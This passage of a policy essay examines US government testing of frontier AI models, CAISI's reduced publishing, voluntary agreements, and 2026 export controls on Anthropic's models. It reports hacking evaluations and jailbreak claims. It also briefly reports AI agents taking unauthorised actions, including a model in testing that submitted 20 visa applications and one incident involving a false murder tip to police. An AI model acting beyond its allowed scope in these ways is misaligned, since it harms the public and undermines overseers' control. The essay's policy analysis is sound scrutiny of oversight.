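This argument applies at least as strongly to models with open weights. If CAISI reports that a company's hosted model is dangerous, the company can still strengthen its safeguards or suspend accounts, but nobody can do that for a model that criminals have already downloaded. Yet the reports that CAISI later published were about open-weight Chinese models.

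### Reports that came out anyway

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after the news of the instruction. CAISI finished testing it on 8 July and published its findings on 17 July. CAISI (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and its hacking abilities to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison, but it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other open-weight Chinese models.

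The full version of CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is 21 pages long. The center could evidently still publish a detailed report and name American models in it, at least when those models were several months old.

CAISI was less open about the newest American models. On 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI planned to release Kimi K3's weights, CAISI (2026) and UK AISI published a joint assessment of that model's hacking abilities. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got to step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

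In a second test, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's choice on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best American models did it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

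The two institutes did not name these American models in the text of the assessment. They also wrote that four publicly released closed-weight models, again unnamed, had completed the network attack, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. Withholding the names protects the companies, but a hospital choosing between two American models can't learn which would be more dangerous if misused.

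The British government discloses more. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) names Anthropic's model and reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking challenges. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the same simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. UK AISI has also published hacking results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The British institute is probably a better source than its US counterpart on the hacking abilities of recent American models.

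In November 2026, the Associated Press (AP) reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the American center had stopped publishing its research. That claim is too broad, because the center published the two July reports, a further item on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (released in August) and the advice on testing methods. The claim is much more accurate for research on American models. The White House may have meant the June instruction to cover only those models, or it may have made exceptions later. The instruction does not seem to be public.

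Scale AI, a research partner of the center, also published results relevant to misuse. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that Scale developed with the center. The questions cover chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses, such as a process that can make either a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible dangerous use. Scale published the overall results but keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

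### Objections in Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. An early version of his office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), mentioned a bipartisan coalition of senators, but only Budd signed the letter.

Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and AI developers. He praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for warning businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together and did not oppose classified work, but he asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". CAISI's two July reports on Chinese models match part of that request, though there is no sign that his letter prompted them.

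Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) asked why CAISI had been unable to publish assessments and why it had removed documents about its testing agreements. He was also worried about reports that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer covered censorship and Communist Party talking points in Chinese models. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was to test for both and publish the results "as appropriate".

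Khanna linked this to instability in CAISI's leadership. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, led the center for four days in April before losing the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director has been acting head since then.

Khanna requested answers by 1 September. The administration does not seem to have published any, and the White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the center in November. The administration has been similarly reluctant to share information about other AI policies. Five Democratic senators had to ask for an unclassified explanation of its policy on restricting access to advanced models, MeriTalk reported. The administration also declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy key documents about its August testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release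 Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, had released the first version of its model, with which 22% of novices could break into a practice network despite the safeguards. It could have truthfully written in its system card that CAISI had tested the model before launch. Many readers would have taken this as a good sign, whatever CAISI had found.

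Anthropic came close to this in its 2024 addendum on Sonnet, but the institutes published the findings it left out. If a company made a similar claim about a new model today, outsiders would probably have no government report to compare it with.

The AP contrasts AI with car safety, where the government crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, so buyers can check carmakers' claims against the results. Some critics worry that the AI center's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry, now that its officials informally report to a White House office. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. If the center's findings stay secret, the public has little chance of telling which side is right.

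The argument for secrecy is that it gives the government deeper access to models. A company might refuse to share a version of its model without safeguards if a bad test result could appear in the news on launch day. The government would then know less, and officials could not warn the company or prepare defences.

This is plausible, but there is little evidence that the June instruction improved access. NIST had already written in May that developers frequently provided models with reduced safeguards. The May statement isn't conclusive, though, because CAISI was not publishing much about American models then either, and the companies may have been relying on that.

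A working jailbreak or a list of weapons questions may have to stay secret, but publishing which model CAISI tested, for how long, on which subjects and with what access would be far less risky. Disclosing whether a serious problem remained at launch is harder to justify, since it could encourage attackers to look for it. Still, OpenAI disclosed roughly this about GPT-5.5 without revealing the method.

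### Evaluators who may publish

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave private evaluators publication rights that NIST has never publicly claimed for its own center. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights.

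OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic's arrangement probably gives METR a wider view of the company, while OpenAI's brings in more organisations with different expertise. Anthropic's power to redact also sounds narrower than OpenAI's, since almost anything about an unreleased model could count as confidential. Much will depend on how often the companies use these powers. Delays matter too, because a report on a flaw is much less useful to customers if it appears months after launch.

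Both arrangements come close to following the advice in the institute's July 2024 draft that developers inform independent parties who could hold them to account. The institute dropped that advice from its second draft, so the two companies now do more on this point than the current guidance recommends.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, which is a little misleading. Bank examiners work for regulators that can order a bank to change what it does, whereas METR has no such power over Anthropic. METR can also publish what it finds, while bank examiners generally have to keep their findings secret.

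## Why did developers cooperate without a legal duty?

Developers probably had several reasons to cooperate, and the importance of each changed over time. In 2024 the agreements required little of OpenAI and Anthropic. In return, the companies got expert testing and the goodwill of a government that was both a customer and a possible regulator. By July 2026 that government had forced Anthropic to take two models offline, so developers had reason to worry about what might happen if they refused. No company seems to have explained its motives in detail, so the best evidence is what the companies did when circumstances changed.

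### Five explanations

| Possible motive | What companies would do if it mattered most |
|---|---|
| Heading off binding law | Cooperate more when legislation looks likely, and lose interest once the threat has passed |
| Government expertise | Choose the most capable testers, and ask for help with dangers that involve secret knowledge |
| Reputation | Publicise the testing, and lose interest if nobody hears about it |
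| Goodwill with a customer and regulator | Cooperate with whoever is in power, even when the government's priorities change |
| Sincere agreement with the aim | Cooperate when it is costly, and support rules that would bind them too |

One company can have several of these motives. Its lobbyists may hope to prevent a law while its safety researchers want better tests.

### From SB 1047 to a new president

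The timing of the first agreements is consistent with a wish to stop California's SB 1047, since NIST announced them while the bill was awaiting Governor Newsom's decision. Opponents of the bill could now argue that federal testing was already under way. OpenAI had opposed the bill that month and wanted the federal government to handle such risks. But Anthropic had told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, so this motive doesn't explain why Anthropic signed.

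Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and in January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order that the agreements were supposed to support. A binding federal rule now looked unlikely. OpenAI and Anthropic could have let the agreements lapse, but they kept working with the institute, gave its testers access to unreleased safeguards and later renegotiated their memoranda. This suggests that preventing a binding rule was not their only motive.

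Staying in the agreements required little of either company, since neither seems to have promised to delay a launch. Leaving might have offended a new administration with a lot of money to spend on AI. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the federal government is a significant customer for many developers. A desire for the government's goodwill therefore explains the companies' cooperation in this period better than fear of legislation does.

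The companies also benefited from the tests, which drew on the government's knowledge of weapons and found flaws they had missed. But expertise can't be the whole explanation. UK AISI has a much larger budget than the American center and a better documented record on safeguards, yet Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, a few months after promising the US government more early access. One difference is that the US government, unlike the UK's, can restrict an American company's exports. Another possible reason is that UK AISI had recently reported that agents took unauthorised actions during its tests.

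Concern for reputation helps explain why executives welcomed the 2024 agreements so publicly, but it explains less about May 2026, when Google declined to comment on its agreement.

### Three more companies sign

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. This caused alarm in Washington, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). By early May the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models, and its officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plans. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their testing agreements around the same time.

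Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* has the most direct evidence on motive. Sources at leading AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House, and according to the article, the labs saw a need to do so "to avoid more draconian steps". This supports the first explanation, at least for 2026. However, the sources were anonymous, and they also wanted to get defensive tools to cybersecurity teams faster.

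xAI's behaviour also fits this explanation. It stayed out of the institute's early work in 2024, when the institute had little power, and signed an agreement when officials were discussing stronger measures. But the models had also become far more dangerous by then, so xAI may have changed its mind about the risk. Because the threat of regulation and the evidence of danger grew together, their effects are almost impossible to separate.

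### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June 2026, after abandoning an earlier version in May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. The signed order allows up to 30. The Next Web describes the 90-day testing in the earlier draft as mandatory. If so, the two versions differ by more than the number of days.

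The process has three steps:

1. Federal agencies develop classified benchmarks for models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer then shares the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they can strengthen their defences. A public release would typically come later.

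If Larkfield, the imaginary developer, handed over a covered model on 1 March and the government used the full period, its trusted partners would get the model on 31 March. If the partners then needed two weeks, the public would have to wait until mid-April. That delay could hurt a company in a close race, so taking part is a better test of sincerity than signing the 2024 agreements was.

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives NIST only a consulting role. The benchmarks measure only hacking, so a model that was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking might not be covered, although the institute's 2024 guidance dealt with both dangers.

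The order expressly states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance", or a system of permits. Lawyers at Fenwick read this as a bar on making the review compulsory. The limit applies only to that section, so officials keep the powers they have under other laws. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form", a qualification that proved sensible.

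### The unpublished August framework

The agencies had until 1 August to turn the order into a working arrangement. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official said they had met the deadline and were discussing next steps. The framework covers tests of models' offensive hacking abilities before wider release, and companies can decline to take part.

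The White House had not published the framework's text as of 10 September, according to CBS News, and it is unclear whether the administration has released it since. Without the text, outsiders can't check which models the framework covers, what a company must hand over, or whether a company that declines will face any consequences. They would need to know the last of these most to judge how voluntary the framework is.

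### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a compulsory power against Anthropic, which had cooperated since 2024. A letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick required the company to get a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

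Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes it as the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the usual public rulemaking. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries of concern.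 Reuters reported that Lutnick wrote that officials feared such agencies in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models.

The main legal question was whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights. Mayer Brown notes that the department had published three opinions since 2009 saying that export controls don't cover remote use of cloud software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, and the bill would have been unnecessary if the controls already applied.

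The government could reply that foreign developers can partly copy a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds this argument weak. The regulations do not count showing a foreigner a program's machine-readable code as an export of this kind, even though an expert can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. The essay also objects that the military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered all foreign nationals.

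Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The regulations define "technology" broadly enough that they might cover model answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. That could support limits on some answers, but Rozenshtein thought the case for banning all foreign access would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards worked.

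The Trump administration and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix a serious jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Although the company said the US government was among the testers who had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, this cooperation evidently did little to protect it.

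An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Three days later Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, so a court may never decide whether they were legal. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick says he withdrew them because of a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users.

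### Cooperation under pressure

The US lifted the controls with conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments that Anthropic made: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke them. In 2024 Anthropic could probably have stopped cooperating with few consequences, but now it risked losing the right to sell its best models abroad.

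OpenAI does not seem to have received a similar letter, but it still agreed to let officials screen GPT-5.6's users when it limited the model at the government's request in late June. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reports the agreement and quotes Sam Altman as saying, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models. So from June onwards, a developer's cooperation is weak evidence that it agrees with the government's aims.

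Anthropic's conduct in the dispute gives some support to the sincerity explanation. While objecting to the order, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power days before the letter arrived. A company that cared only about avoiding regulation would be unlikely to ask for this, although it might prefer a predictable law to sudden letters. But if Sacks's account is right, Anthropic also refused to withdraw a model when officials asked. It may sincerely believe in government oversight but trust its own judgement more than the government's.

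The difference between a request and an order became less clear that autumn. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, the six signers promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) reports that the accord created no regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

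Ten days later, Anthropic told the government about several incidents involving its models. A State Department official said that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. Another incident involved a false tip to the Philadelphia police about a murder. The leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force responded that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". But Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement did not make clear how the government would enforce this or penalise a company that failed to report an incident.

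The statement referred to companies' "obligations" and to a memorandum with the leading labs, but cited no law. A developer's lawyers might conclude that the company had no legal duty to report, but after June they would probably still advise the company to report.

### Who oversees the testers

Three heads of the institute, Elizabeth Kelly, Collin Burns and Chris Fall, have left since February 2025. In November 2026, ABC News reported that it still had no permanent leader.

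The White House has taken a larger role. On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's brief tenure. A White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leadership closer to where the White House made decisions on AI. That month Trump also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar.

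In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried the AP's report that center officials were informally answering to a White House office, an arrangement that had raised concerns about their independence. The center never had much formal independence, since it belongs to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. But NIST's staff mostly measure things and leave the policy to others, which may have made it easier for companies to share unreleased models with them.

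Suppose Larkfield gives the center a version of its model without safeguards, and the model is very good at hacking. If the testers answer to officials who also help decide whether to restrict models, Larkfield may worry that the result will be used against it and share less next time. But a warning from the center might also reach someone who can act on it much sooner. None of the five developers with agreements seems to have withdrawn publicly over the change.

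### Should the government rely on voluntary cooperation?

Critics of the voluntary approach point out that a developer that refuses a test or ignores the results breaks no law. The Congressional Research Service warns that the June order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money and leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have for work such as benchmarking.

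Export controls strengthen another criticism, that companies depend on political favour, even if they seem to supply the missing enforcement. The government had already blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" before it restricted Fable and Mythos. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the restrictions. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of hostility. But without published criteria, Anthropic had no good way to show that officials had treated it differently from its competitors, and the public had no good way to tell whether they were too lenient with the others.

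Rozenshtein concluded that Congress must set standards and a defined process if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off. Anthropic wanted much the same. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill before Congress, would require testing of certain models before deployment.

Defenders of voluntary cooperation can point to its speed and flexibility. The institute signed its first two agreements within a year of its creation, and CAISI's testers later got a serious flaw in ChatGPT Agent fixed in one business day. The parties also rewrote the 2024 agreements when the government's priorities changed, whereas Congress might have needed years to amend a statute. Any tests written into law in 2024 would probably be much too easy for today's models.

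The best argument for the voluntary agreements is that they gave the government access that no federal statute had secured. Biden's reporting rules required companies to describe their tests but did not let officials run their own. Those rules ended when Trump revoked the order behind them, while the agreements continued. That counts in the agreements' favour, though a reporting duty enacted by Congress would also have survived the change of president.
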